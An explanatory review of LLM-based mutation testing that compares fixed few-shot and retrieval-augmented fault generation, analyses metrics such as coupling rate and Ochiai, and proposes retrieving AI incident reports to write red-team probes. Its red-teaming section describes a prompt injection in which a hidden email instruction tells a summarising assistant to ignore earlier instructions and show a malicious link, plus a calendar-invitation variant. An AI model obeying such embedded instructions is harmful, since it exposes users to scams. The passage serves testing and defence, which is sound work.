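# Retrieving past failures to generate realistic software faults and AI red-teaming prompts

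## What fault generation, retrieval and red-teaming are

Fault generation means deliberately putting defects into a program, usually to find out whether its tests would catch them. Large language models (LLMs) can do this partly by imitation: the prompt shows the model a few real bugs, and the model writes similar ones for the code it is given. The example bugs can be the same every time, or a search program can pick them from a large corpus of past bugs to suit each new piece of code. It is unclear whether the search makes the faults more realistic and varied, and whether any improvement comes from the search itself, since a system built around it may change several other things as well. The answers also matter to people who test AI systems, because they have public reports of past AI incidents, and a model might write better test prompts if it were given a relevant report.

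Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, give an example of the search at work. Their system, SMART, started from a piece of Java code with this line in it:

```java
int seriesCount = dataset.getRowCount();
```

The same piece of code had an `if` condition that chained `get...()` and `equals()` calls. In its corpus SMART found an old bug in code of similar shape, where a developer had written `COLUMN_EDGE` and the fix changed it to `ROW_EDGE`. With that example in the prompt, the model changed the line to:

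```java
int seriesCount = dataset.getColumnCount();
```

The example probably comes from JFreeChart, a Java charting library that contains the original line followed by a condition of the same form. The method there collects the entries of a chart's legend. Each row of the dataset is one data series (say, a product), and the columns might be months. The correct code makes one legend entry per product, but the faulty code counts the months instead, so with twelve products and three months, nine products are missing from the legend. With three products and three months, the legend is correct, so a test that happens to use a square table still passes. A programmer could easily make this mistake and a carelessly written test would miss it, which is roughly what a tester wants from a planted fault.

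### Planting faults to test the tests

A test suite is a set of small programs that run the code and check the results. If every test passes, either the code is correct or the tests have missed its faults. Many developers judge their tests by code coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. But as *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) points out, coverage shows only that a line ran, not how well any test checked the result. Testers can assess this by planting known faults in the code and counting how many the suite catches. A suite that misses many planted faults will probably miss real ones too.

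Mutation testing makes this routine. A tool makes a copy of the program with one small planted fault, called a mutant, and runs the tests on it. A test kills the mutant if its result differs from its result on the original program. A mutant that no test kills survives, and points to a gap in the test suite. The usual summary figure is the mutation score, the fraction of mutants that are killed. Some changes, however, make no difference to what the program does. No test can kill these equivalent mutants, and no general procedure can recognise them all. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, cite estimates that they make up 5–20% of mutants.

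Real bugs are often bigger and messier than small artificial changes, and the traditional reason for expecting the changes to be informative about them anyway is the coupling effect. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) used the term for the observation that tests which uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. This claim has held up reasonably well. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 real faults from five open-source applications and found a statistically significant correlation between detecting mutants and detecting real faults, independently of code coverage.

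At Google, Petrović and colleagues went back over 1,502 high-priority bugs that developers had already fixed. For each one they generated mutants on the lines that the fix touched, in both the buggy and the fixed version. For 1,043 of the bugs (70%) there was at least one mutant that survived in the buggy version and died in the fixed one, because the tests that came with the fix killed it. Had a developer seen that mutant during code review and written a test for it, the test might have caught the bug. (Might: nobody can rerun history with the mutant on the screen.)

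The other 30% of bugs are more relevant here. Petrović and colleagues inspected 50 of them by hand. In 23 cases they could think of no general rule that would have produced a suitable mutant. In 14 an existing rule was too weak, and in 13 the tool lacked the rule. In a noticeable part of the sample, the programmer had used the wrong variable or function name, as in the confusion of rows with columns. A tool could try swapping names everywhere, but earlier work found that such rules can easily quadruple the number of mutants, and developers who have to review them will soon stop doing so.

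### Rules, models and what real bugs look like

Google's tool uses five rules. Three replace an arithmetic, comparison or logical operator with another of the same kind (`+` with `-`, for instance). The fourth inserts an operator such as a negation, and the fifth deletes a block of statements. Rules like these take little compute to apply, and the resulting code nearly always compiles.

They also look rather unlike the mistakes people make. In *Mutations*, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce compared the standard rules with developers' changes in the revision histories of more than 5,000 projects in C, Java, Python and Haskell. A typical fault involved three to four tokens (a token is a single name, number or symbol) and seldom matched any of the rules. Among small Java changes confined to one place, swaps of one binary operator for another made up about 0.3%. This figure covers all small changes,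 not just bug fixes, so it is only a rough guide to bugs, but the rate among bugs would have to be many times higher for writing `+` instead of `-` to be a typical mistake.

A mutant that resembles no bug anyone ever wrote can still be useful, because it may fail the same tests as a real bug. This is how crude mutants can have predictive value. But the rules that produce them don't account for what the code is about, so they can't single out rows and columns as a pair that people mix up.

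An LLM has at least seen a lot of code in which people mixed them up. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), from largely the same team that later built SMART, compared LLMs with older tools on 851 real Java bugs. Mutants from Major, a rule-based tool, introduced 2 new kinds of syntax element into the code, while those from the study's own prompt, LLMut, introduced 49 with a DeepSeek model. Almost 70% of Major's mutants were a single edit away from the original. However, more of LLMut's mutants were unusable. With GPT-4o, 76.4% of them compiled and 7.8% duplicated either the original code or another mutant, while about 97% of Major's compiled and none were duplicates.

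Industry has nevertheless adopted the idea. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a tool called ACH, which takes a concern written in plain language, uses an LLM to turn it into faulty code, and then generates tests to catch the fault.

The quality of the faults depends heavily on what else is in the prompt. Kiele and colleagues asked five LLMs for subtle bugs in 164 short Python exercises. They counted a mutant as a success if it passed the exercise's few existing tests but failed a much larger hidden suite. The rule-based tool mutmut succeeded 4.4% of the time and the LLMs 12.2%. When the prompt also contained the existing tests, the LLMs' rate rose to 87.7%. Seeing the tests makes them easier to evade, but adding them to the prompt still raised the success rate far more than switching from mutmut to LLMs did. Worked examples can also be added to a prompt.

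### Fixed examples and retrieved ones

Few-shot prompting means including a few worked examples of a task in the prompt, so the model can pick up the pattern without further training. LLMut's prompt has six examples from QuixBugs, a collection of 40 real Java bugs. The team drew bugs at random and kept each one whose change differed in kind from those already chosen, until they had six. One example replaces `while (!queue.isEmpty())` with `while (true)`, another replaces `return depth==0;` with `return true;`, and a third swaps two arguments, changing `bin_op.apply(b,a)` to `bin_op.apply(a,b)`. This is a fixed few-shot prompt, meaning the model sees the same six examples whether it is asked to put a bug in a chart legend or a date parser.

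To choose examples that suit the code, a program needs some measure of how alike two pieces of code are. The common approach is an embedding: a neural network called an encoder converts each piece of text or code into a long list of numbers, a vector, and its training tends to put similar pieces close together. Closeness can then be ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance,

$$d(u,v)=\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i-v_i)^2}.$$

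Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. If the new code is at (1, 2) and two stored bugs are at (1, 3) and (4, 6), the distances are 1 and 5, so the first bug is the better match. Nearest-neighbour search measures these distances across the whole corpus and returns the few closest bugs.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program embeds the new input, fetches the nearest stored items and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The model itself is unchanged. In SMART, the stored items are bug-fix pairs, each holding the faulty and corrected code of one repaired bug. Reading a pair from corrected to faulty code shows how to introduce the bug instead of how to fix it. In the legend example, the pair read this way changes `ROW_EDGE` to `COLUMN_EDGE`, and the model made the same row-to-column change to `getRowCount()`.

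For the legend method, the two kinds of prompt compare like this:

| | Fixed few-shot prompt (LLMut) | Retrieved examples (SMART) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the examples come from | 40 bugs in QuixBugs | 130,000 bugs from open-source Java projects |
| When the choice happens | once, before any testing | anew for each piece of code |
| How many the model sees | six | six |
| One example it sees | `apply(b,a)` becomes `apply(a,b)` | `ROW_EDGE` becomes `COLUMN_EDGE` |

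The fixed prompt might still work here. Swapping two arguments is loosely related to swapping rows and columns, and a capable model might get from one to the other without help. The retrieved example makes that step much smaller.

The tester assumes that the new code is correct, so the program has no bug to match against. It can only look for old code that resembles the new code, in the hope that similar code attracts similar mistakes. In the legend example, Wang and colleagues describe two similarities, an assignment to a local variable and a chain of calls in a condition, and neither has anything to do with rows. The encoder may also have picked up the shared vocabulary, or the match may have been lucky. We can't tell which from a single example that they chose to illustrate their own method.

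### Red-teaming

The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s for people who modelled how the Soviet Union would behave, and computer security later adopted it. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) trace this history in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and find little agreement on what the term means for AI. A US presidential executive order defined AI red-teaming very broadly, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In practice, a tester sends an AI system inputs that might make it misbehave and looks at what happens.

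*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team imitates both attackers and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. In one example of an attack, a scammer emails a user whose AI assistant summarises their email. The message contains a hidden instruction to ignore earlier instructions and output a malicious link. If the assistant treats the text of the email as a command, it shows the user the link.

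A probe is a prompt, or a task with its environment, made to find out whether an AI system fails. Here the probe is the hidden instruction together with the mailbox around it. The AI model being tested is the target model. In mutation testing, the outcome can be decided mechanically by checking whether a test gives the same result as before. A reply in ordinary language usually has no single correct value to compare it with, so red-teaming needs a judge to decide whether the target model failed. The judge may be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts replies into acceptable and unacceptable) or another LLM. The attack success rate is the share of probes that the judge counts as having made the target model fail.

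People have written many of these probes by hand. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of risk because it was easy to get harmful outputs there, and harder areas may have gone untested. Language models can write far more probes, but they still need a source of ideas about what to try.

One possible source is an incident database, which collects public reports of events in which an AI system caused harm or was shown to be able to, much as a bug tracker collects reports of software faults. The proposal is that past incidents could guide the writing of probes as past bugs guide the writing of planted faults. Suppose such a database held a report of the email attack above, and a company wanted to test a new assistant that reads calendar invitations. A program would embed a description of the assistant, search the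 database and retrieve the email report. An LLM would then write an invitation with an instruction hidden in its notes field, as SMART's model adapted an old confusion of rows and columns to a chart legend.

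## How the realism of a generated fault is measured

Researchers call a planted fault realistic for at least four reasons. It may look like an edit a programmer would make, such as calling `getColumnCount()` instead of `getRowCount()`. It may make the program misbehave as a real bug did, so that the same tests fail. It may belong to a collection that contains each kind of mistake about as often as programmers make it. Finally, a developer who sees the fault may agree that it deserves a test. A fault can have any one of these properties without the others. Offutt and Hayes (1995) distinguished a fault's text from its behaviour, and most published numbers still concern those two properties.

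### Usable mutants

A mutant has to be usable before anyone can ask whether it is realistic. Let $A$ be all the mutants a model generates and $C$ the ones that compile. Within $C$, let $D$ be the duplicates (identical to the original code or to another mutant) and $E$ the equivalent mutants. In the LLMut study, Wang and colleagues use three rates:

$$\text{compilable}=\frac{|C|}{|A|},\qquad \text{duplicate}=\frac{|D|}{|A|},\qquad \text{equivalent}=\frac{|E|}{|C-D|}.$$

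Ideally a tester would keep only $C-D-E$, but in practice testers discard only the duplicates and keep $C-D$, arguing that $E$ is small. Wang and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that 3.1% of mutants were equivalent for GPT-4o and 2.0% for the rule-based tool Major, below the 5–20% that Kiele and colleagues cite. Suppose a model writes 100 mutants, 80 compile, and 10 of those are duplicates. The remaining 70 count as valid, though perhaps two or three of them are undetected equivalent mutants.

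Validity is a low bar. Replacing the number of legend entries with zero gives a perfectly valid mutant.

### Failing the same tests

To compare behaviour, researchers start from a bug that developers have already fixed. They generate mutants from the fixed version, where every test passes, and record which tests fail on each mutant. Call that set $F_m$ for a mutant $m$, and let $F_b$ be the bug-revealing tests, which fail on the buggy version and pass on the fixed one. With $M$ as the set of valid mutants, the coupling rate is the share of mutants that at least one bug-revealing test kills:

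$$\text{coupling rate}=\frac{|\{m\in M: F_m\cap F_b\neq\emptyset\}|}{|M|}.$$

SMART's real-bug detection rate turns this round and counts tests. It is the share of bug-revealing tests that kill at least one mutant:

$$\text{detection rate}=\frac{|\{t\in F_b: t\in F_m \text{ for some } m\in M\}|}{|F_b|}.$$

The same team's LLMut study also reports a "real bug detection rate", but there it is a share of bugs, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable.

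Both rates ask only whether there is any overlap. The Ochiai coefficient measures how much:

$$\text{Ochiai}(m,b)=\frac{|F_m\cap F_b|}{\sqrt{|F_m|\times|F_b|}}.$$

If a mutant fails 3 tests, the bug fails 4, and 2 of those tests are the same, the coefficient is $2/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.58. It is 1 when the mutant and the bug fail exactly the same tests, and 0 when they have no failing tests in common. To score a whole system, Wang and colleagues average the coefficient over the valid mutants for each bug, then average those results over the bugs.

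One more measure is useful for comparison. Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing Studies*, discuss the fault detection probability, $|F_m\cap F_b|/|F_m|$, which is the chance that a test that kills the mutant also reveals the bug. Here are four imaginary mutants, set against a bug that fails 4 tests out of a suite of 250:

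| Mutant | Tests that fail | Shared with the bug | Coupled | Fault detection probability | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial match | 3 | 2 | yes | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Narrow match | 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 0.50 |
| Crashes at once | 250 | 4 | yes | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Survives | 0 | 0 | no | undefined | 0 (by convention) |

The crashing mutant is useless because any test suite would catch it, but it still counts as coupled. It alone would also raise SMART's detection rate for this bug to 100%. Only the last two columns show the problem. This matters in practice because many coupled mutants are rather crude. In the LLMut study, 50.8% of the mutants from DeepSeek-V3 were coupled, but only 11.2% failed exactly the bug's tests. Another 33.1% failed some of the bug's tests along with unrelated tests.

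The narrow match shows why Ojdanic and colleagues want different measures for different uses. Judging by the existing tests, any test that kills that mutant will also catch the bug, so the mutant is ideal for suggesting new tests. But it is a mediocre stand-in for the bug in an experiment, because three tests that reveal the bug don't kill the mutant. The two measures often disagree. Only 23% of the mutants with a fault detection probability above 0.8 also had an Ochiai coefficient above 0.8.

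Ochiai is also a coarse measure for most real bugs in these collections, because they have a single bug-revealing test. Only 114 of the 592 bugs that Ojdanic and colleagues studied had more than one failing test. When just one test reveals the bug, the coefficient is either 0 or $1/\sqrt{|F_m|}$, and any mutant that fails only that test gets a perfect 1, whatever else it does to the program.

### Does a fault that looks real behave like one?

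Retrieval works on the text of code, so if it helps at all, its most direct effect should be to make faults look more like edits people have made. Those faults might not behave more like real bugs, because Ojdanic and colleagues found hardly any connection between looking like a real bug and behaving like one.

One study took 592 real Java bugs from 15 open-source projects and generated mutants with four very different tools. It measured textual similarity with BLEU, a machine translation score based on the short runs of tokens two texts share, and behavioural similarity with the Ochiai coefficient. The correlation between the two was below 0.1. The average Ochiai coefficient was 0.419 among the mutants closest in text to the real bug, 0.402 among the most distant, and 0.406 among mutants picked at random.

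In one of the paper's examples, a Java method looks something up and returns null if the lookup finds nothing. In the real bug, the programmer left out this check. PiTest, a rule-based tool, kept the check but replaced its condition with `true`, so that it always passes. The two versions do the same thing, but their BLEU score is only 0.48.

The result does not establish that textual similarity is irrelevant, for two reasons. First, the team excluded from the groups any mutant that shared no failing test with the bug, so the averages can't show whether textually similar mutants are more likely to share one. Second, BLEU had little room to vary, presumably because a mutant and a bug are both small changes to the same long file. It averaged 0.955 for the mutants closest to the bug in behaviour and 0.953 for the most distant. A measure that compared only the edits might have shown a larger difference.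 Still, the team saw the same pattern when it looked only at mutants in the methods that the bug fix had changed, and textual similarity should not be taken as evidence of similar behaviour unless the tests have been run.

DeepMutation, one of the four tools, is an early relative of the retrieval systems. It learned to write faults from about 787,000 bug-fixing changes on GitHub. It produced at least one mutant with an Ochiai coefficient of 1 for only 9.8% of the real bugs, compared with 65.1% for PiTest, which uses fixed rules. DeepMutation's mutants tended to change too much at once, and they were killed by ten more tests on average than the other tools' mutants. Learning from a large corpus of real bugs evidently doesn't guarantee realistic behaviour, though DeepMutation is a much older and weaker kind of model than the ones in SMART.

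### Mutants as stand-ins for real bugs

Just and colleagues asked whether a test that catches a real bug also kills mutants that the other tests miss. For each of their 357 bugs, they built pairs of test suites that differed only by a test that reveals the bug. For 73% of the bugs, adding that test killed at least one more mutant. This is a much stricter definition of coupling than SMART's, because a mutant that every test kills doesn't count. The effect was small. When the added test ran no code that the suite hadn't already run, it killed two more mutants on average, and 40% of such tests killed none.

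The team examined the other 27%, 95 bugs, by hand. Stronger versions of existing rules would have covered 25 of them, and new rules another 7. The team could not think of a suitable rule for the remaining 63. In 37 of those, the programmer had got the algorithm wrong, which a one-line change probably could not imitate. Another five are more promising, because the programmer had called a similar but wrong method, such as `getPct` (a percentage) instead of `getCumPct` (a cumulative percentage). As with swapped variable names, a rule that tried every alternative would produce too many mutants. But a language model can use the names to predict which two a person might confuse, and a retrieved example of such a confusion might lead it to generate a similar one.

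Just and colleagues had found a correlation between killing mutants and detecting real bugs. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) argued in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* that large test suites do more of both because they contain more tests. When they compared suites of equal size, the correlations fell from roughly 0.35–0.75 to 0.05–0.20. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), including Just, replied in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that suite size is not a confounding variable.

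That dispute is about how to grade test suites. Papadakis and colleagues also report a finding that is more useful for judging the faults themselves. Fewer than 1% of mutants behaved like the real bug, but half of the bugs had at least one mutant with an Ochiai coefficient of 0.9 or more. Because a large set of mutants often contains a good match, a tool can look better just by generating more of them.

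### More mutants, more detections

Suppose each mutant independently has a 5% chance that a given bug-revealing test kills it. The chance that the test kills at least one of $n$ mutants is

$$1-(1-0.05)^n,$$

which is 40% for 10 mutants and 79% for 30. The detection rate has nearly doubled and the mutants are no better than before. The expected coupling rate for this test is 5% in both cases, since it is a share of the mutants.

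Any score that depends on the best mutant behaves the same way. *IBIR* (2020) describes a tool that plants faults to imitate a written bug report. With 100 faults per bug, the best Ochiai coefficient exceeded 0.5 for more than half of the bugs, whereas with 10 faults the claim is only that it was above 0 for many of them. Ojdanic and colleagues measured the effect across tools. Using all their mutants, IBIR, PiTest and a third tool, μBERT, produced an exact behavioural match for 76%, 65% and 61% of real bugs. Cut down to DeepMutation's number of mutants, they managed 45%, 42% and 44%. Most of the gap between the tools disappeared. (DeepMutation itself, at 9.8%, was still far behind, so its poor result was not just a matter of volume.)

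Real mutants aren't independent. Many fail the same tests, so the hundredth adds very little. In the LLMut study, PiTest generated 340,728 mutants and detected 40.1% of the bugs, while Major detected 66.9% with 20,831. Generating more mutants helps a given tool, but it doesn't make up for mutants that are all alike or in the wrong places.

The distribution of mutants over bugs also matters. For the SMART study, Wang and colleagues ran LLMut with GPT-4o on 1,290 bugs from programming contests and got only 1,900 mutants, about 6% of what the prompts had requested. Of these, 63% were coupled, but the detection rate SMART reports for this run was 7%. The model probably wrote many mutants for a few bugs and no usable ones for the rest. The average Ochiai coefficient was only 0.04, although LLMut reached 0.43 with another model at a similar coupling rate. That gap is hard to explain unless bugs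 without valid mutants were counted as zeros in the average. If so, the average isn't purely a measure of quality either, and a system can raise it by producing valid mutants for more bugs.

A fair comparison of realism therefore gives each system the same number of valid mutants for each bug, not just the same total. If one system has more, the experimenter can draw a random subset and repeat the draw, as Ojdanic and colleagues did 100 times. The extra mutants still matter, because a system that returns two mutants when asked for thirty is less useful to a tester. But reliability in following the prompt is separate from realism, and a single detection rate mixes the two.

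### Frequency in the field and acceptance by developers

Neither Ochiai nor the coupling rate measures whether a set of faults has the right mix. A tool could produce faults that each match a real bug and still produce far too many off-by-one errors. To check the mix, researchers would need a representative sample of the bugs people make, and the standard collections are not representative. Just and colleagues began with 1,179 code changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. They could compile 836 of these, reproduce the bug with a test in 437, and separate the fix from unrelated changes in 357. Bugs that nobody noticed, or that no automated test can trigger, could not be included. The team argued that this selection was unlikely to favour particular types of fault. That argument may be good enough for their own question about correlation, but it is a weak basis for estimating how common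 each type is.

Some researchers avoid claiming that their generated faults are realistic. *An Empirical Study of Foundation Models for Variability-Induced Compilation Errors* (2026) tested language models on 95 planted faults and five historical bugs in C code. It treats the planted faults as controlled scenarios and only the historical bugs as direct, though limited, evidence about natural faults.

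Researchers have studied developer acceptance even less, although it decides whether anyone uses the tool. *An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing* (2018) examined how developers perceive mutants and how much effort unproductive ones take, and concluded that killing every mutant is neither practical nor desirable. A developer can reject a mutant that would score well on Ochiai, perhaps because the test needed to kill it seems pointless. Human judgement isn't a safe guide to the other kinds of realism, either. In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005), mutants resembled real faults, while hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than real ones. Only one of the study's programs had real faults, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

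### The limits of comparing with one known bug

Every behavioural score above compares a mutant with the particular bug that developers made and fixed in that code. Suppose the recorded bug in the chart-legend method was a reversed check for missing data, and the test that exposed it used a table with one row and one column. The mutant that counts columns instead of rows passes this test because the two counts are equal. If no other test catches it, it is uncoupled and its Ochiai coefficient is 0, the lowest possible score. Yet a programmer could easily make the same mistake, and the mutant has revealed a gap in the tests, which is what testers want mutants to do.

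The score can also overstate a model's ability. A model that reproduces the historical bug memorized from its training data gets a perfect score without showing that it can invent faults for new code.

The scores are still informative when averaged over hundreds of bugs, because a system whose mutants regularly fail the same tests as real bugs is probably producing faults that are realistic in some way. The scores are unfair to faults that nobody has made yet, which may affect two competing systems about equally or may penalize the more inventive one more. Retrieval could plausibly make a system less inventive by steering the model towards well-known mistakes, or more inventive by steering it towards mistakes it would not otherwise have generated.

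Some measures need no reference bug. *Intent-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) describes a method that alters the written description of what a program should do and derives faulty versions of the program, called mutants, from the altered description. The paper evaluates whether the mutants are valid and diverse, and which of them subsume others. Mutant A subsumes mutant B if at least one test kills A and every test that kills A also kills B, so A is at least as hard to catch. Such measures don't penalize a plausible fault for being one that nobody has made yet, but they also don't penalize a subtle fault that no programmer would ever make.

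## Replacing fixed examples with retrieved bug fixes

The baseline for retrieval is LLMut, which shows the model the same six bugs regardless of the code. Its first version appeared in *An Exploratory Study on Using Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024), which covered four models and 440 real Java bugs. The aim then was to find out whether LLMs were useful for mutation testing, and the examples were one of several settings.

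The LLMut team tried different numbers of examples, and according to Wang and colleagues, using anywhere from five to ten made no statistically significant difference. Adding more examples of the same kind therefore doesn't seem to help, but better-suited examples might. The team had picked the original six to differ from each other rather than to suit the code at hand. SMART also uses six examples but chooses them differently.

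Another LLMut result suggests that extra context doesn't always help. A prompt that included the existing unit tests did slightly worse than the one without them. Kiele and colleagues, who improved their results greatly by showing the model the tests, suspect that LLMut merely appended them, while their own prompt told the model to find a gap in the tests and write a bug that the tests would miss. They didn't test this explanation directly. If it is right, SMART may be getting less out of its retrieved bugs than it could, because its prompt lists them under a heading for examples and gives no instructions for using them.

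### How SMART works

The 130,000 Java bugs in the corpus are all "single-hunk", meaning each fix changed one continuous stretch of code. SMART embeds them with the encoder of CodeT5, a model pretrained on source code, and retrieves the six bug-fix pairs nearest to the new code by Euclidean distance.

Wang and colleagues describe encoding the corrected code in each pair as the search key in their introduction, but the buggy code in their description of the method. The corrected code would make more sense, since the tester's code is also presumed correct. But the two versions differ by only one hunk, so their vectors are probably close and the choice may hardly matter.

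SMART also cuts each method into chunks and mutates them one at a time. It finds every `if`, `for`, `while`, `do-while` and `try` statement and works upwards from the bottom of the method, so that it reaches inner statements before outer ones. Each statement becomes a chunk, together with any variable declarations directly above it. The leftover lines form chunks of their own. Take this made-up method body:

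```java
int total = 0;
for (Item item : items) {
    if (item.isPaid()) {
        total += item.getPrice();
    }
}
return total;
```

The three-line `if` statement becomes the first chunk. The rest of the `for` statement (its opening line and closing brace) forms another chunk with the declaration of `total`. The `return` line is a chunk by itself.

LLMut would send this method to the model once and ask for seven mutants, one per line. SMART sends three prompts, asking for three, three and one. Each prompt contains the whole method, but the model may change only the lines in the current chunk, and only one line per mutant. Each chunk gets its own six retrieved examples. The model has to return its mutants as a structured list showing each changed line before and after the change, which a program then reads.

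The last component is fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts the model itself. The model is trained on 13,760 mutants from the LLMut study, all coupled with real bugs. Some were generated by LLMs and others by older tools, including the rule-based Major. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce similar mutants, so it directly targets one of the measures used in the evaluation.

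### Results on 1,991 bugs

The evaluation used 701 bugs from Defects4J, a collection from open-source projects, and 1,290 from ConDefects, a collection of faulty submissions to AtCoder programming contests. The Defects4J bugs are harder to work with, since each involves two methods and about 250 tests on average, compared with one method and 26 tests in ConDefects. Wang and colleagues ran SMART with GPT-4o and five open models of 6.7 to 32 billion parameters. They could not fine-tune GPT-4o, so it had only retrieval and chunking. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and a current model might need less help.

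There was a second baseline besides LLMut. LLMorpheus, which Tip, Bell and Schäfer developed for JavaScript, replaces a piece of code with a placeholder and asks the model to fill it in with something faulty. It uses no worked examples at all. The headline results, pooled over both collections, were:

| | LLMorpheus | LLMut | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-bug detection rate | 31.99% | 57.86% | 92.61% |
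| Average Ochiai coefficient | 0.102 | 0.256 | 0.384 |
| Coupling rate | 52.23% | 53.12% | 54.94% |

Detection rose by 35 percentage points over LLMut, but coupling rose by less than two, which would be surprising if the individual mutants had become much more realistic.

Wang and colleagues define the detection rate as the share of bug-revealing tests that kill at least one mutant, but they almost certainly calculated it as the share of bugs with at least one revealing test that kills one of the bug's mutants. Of the 26 detection rates they publish for individual runs, 25 correspond to a whole number of bugs out of 701 or 1,290, the total numbers of bugs. This would be very unlikely if the rates were shares of tests. The one exception, LLMut with GPT-4o on Defects4J, could be a typo. On that reading, SMART's detection rate of 92.61% means that it missed about one bug in fourteen.

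Recomputing the pooled averages from the individual runs confirms that they weight each run by the number of mutants it produced. LLMut's best model by far, Qwen-2.5-32B, supplied 41% of LLMut's mutants, which raises LLMut's average. A plain average over the runs would give LLMut about 40% detection and SMART 92%, so on this measure the weighting favours the baseline. Pooling also hides part of the gain in coupling, which rose from 37.9% to 40.6% on Defects4J and from 66.1% to 70.5% on ConDefects. The combined gain is smaller than either of these because LLMut got a larger share of its mutants from ConDefects than SMART did, and coupling is easier there.

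LLMorpheus deserves more attention than its headline figures suggest. On Defects4J its coupling rate was 48.6%, higher than in any run of LLMut or SMART. With the same GPT-4o, LLMorpheus detected 360 bugs there using about 1,900 valid mutants, while LLMut detected about 210 using 5,100. LLMorpheus did badly on ConDefects, but the Defects4J result still shows that six fixed examples can be worse than none, at least when the rest of the prompt also differs.

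Wang and colleagues also tried the mutants in two practical tasks, with mixed results. One was to order tests so that those killing the most mutants run first, in the hope of exposing the real bug early. On a scale where 1 is best, switching from LLMut to SMART with Qwen-2.5-32B improved the score from 0.818 to 0.867 on Defects4J but lowered it from 0.882 to 0.866 on ConDefects. The other task was to locate a bug by mutating the buggy program and watching which tests change their result. On ConDefects, with the same model and a ranking method called MUSE, SMART ranked a faulty line first for 132 bugs, compared with 106 for LLMut. But the average position of the first faulty line worsened from 58th to 85th.

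### More mutants or better ones

SMART produced about 240,000 mutants over all its runs and LLMut about 120,000, although SMART requested fewer. A larger set detects more bugs even if its mutants are no better, so the fairest available check is to compare the two systems model by model. The table's mutant counts exclude duplicates and code that doesn't compile, and its last column averages the Ochiai coefficient over detected bugs only.

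| Model and collection | System | Valid mutants | Bugs detected | Coupling rate | Ochiai, all bugs | Ochiai, detected bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Defects4J | LLMut | 5,100 | 29.91% | 37.89% | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| | SMART, no fine-tuning | 14,700 | 89.44% | 37.24% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, Defects4J | LLMut | 15,100 | 77.75% | 37.32% | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| | SMART | 17,800 | 92.87% | 42.77% | 0.29 | 0.31 |
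| GPT-4o, ConDefects | LLMut | 1,900 | 7.36% | 63.29% | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| | SMART, no fine-tuning | 11,600 | 78.76% | 62.94% | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, ConDefects | LLMut | 24,300 | 80.62% | 66.04% | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| | SMART | 20,400 | 94.50% | 72.37% | 0.50 | 0.53 |

With GPT-4o on Defects4J, SMART generated 17,579 mutants, up from LLMut's 6,519, and detection tripled. But coupling stayed level, meaning that a randomly chosen SMART mutant was no more likely than an LLMut mutant to fail a bug-revealing test.

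LLMut's low output with GPT-4o is suspicious, because GPT-4o returned only 14% of the requested mutants on Defects4J and 6% on ConDefects, while the much smaller Qwen-2.5-32B returned 51% and 76%. These figures count only mutants that a program could read from the model's answer. GPT-4o may have written many mutants in the wrong format, or stopped after a few. Either problem might have a much simpler solution than a corpus of 130,000 bugs.

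Qwen-2.5-32B gives a better comparison because LLMut and SMART generated almost the same raw number of mutants on Defects4J (23,708 and 23,083). Detection was still 15 points higher with SMART, and coupling was 5 points higher. On ConDefects, SMART detected more bugs with fewer mutants, so the number of mutants can't fully explain the improvement.

The distribution of mutants across the bugs probably explains much of the rest. LLMut's Qwen run averaged about 21 valid mutants per Defects4J bug, and 37% of them were coupled. If those mutants had been independent and evenly spread, they would have detected practically every bug, but they missed 156. Some bugs must have had few or no mutants, or mutants that all missed the bug in the same way.

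Chunking would leave fewer methods without mutants even if it did nothing for quality. If half of a model's answers are unusable, making one call per method leaves half the methods with no mutants. Five independent calls per method reduce that to one method in 32, although the expected number of mutants is the same. Chunking also forces the model to mutate every part of the method instead of the same few lines repeatedly.

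The Ochiai average also depends on the spread, because bugs without valid mutants appear to count as zero. A bug also scores zero if its mutants share none of its failing tests, so dividing the average by the detection rate gives the average over detected bugs. The table shows that the large gains disappear after this division. With Qwen-2.5-32B, the average over detected bugs falls slightly on both collections, from 0.325 to 0.314 and from 0.534 to 0.525.

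SMART's mutants may still have been closer to the real bugs. The bugs that only SMART detected may be harder, which would lower its average. Scores for the bugs that both systems detected would show whether its mutants were closer, but the published tables don't give results for individual bugs.

Wang and colleagues also report 300 Defects4J bugs with an average Ochiai coefficient of at least 0.8 for SMART with Qwen-2.5-32B. This can't be right as described, because 300 such bugs would alone raise the overall average to 0.34, and the reported average is 0.29. The count probably includes any bug with at least one mutant that scores 0.8 or more. If so, SMART found close matches for about as many bugs as LLMut did, with 300 against 278 on Defects4J and 712 against 730 on ConDefects.

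### Why coupling rose

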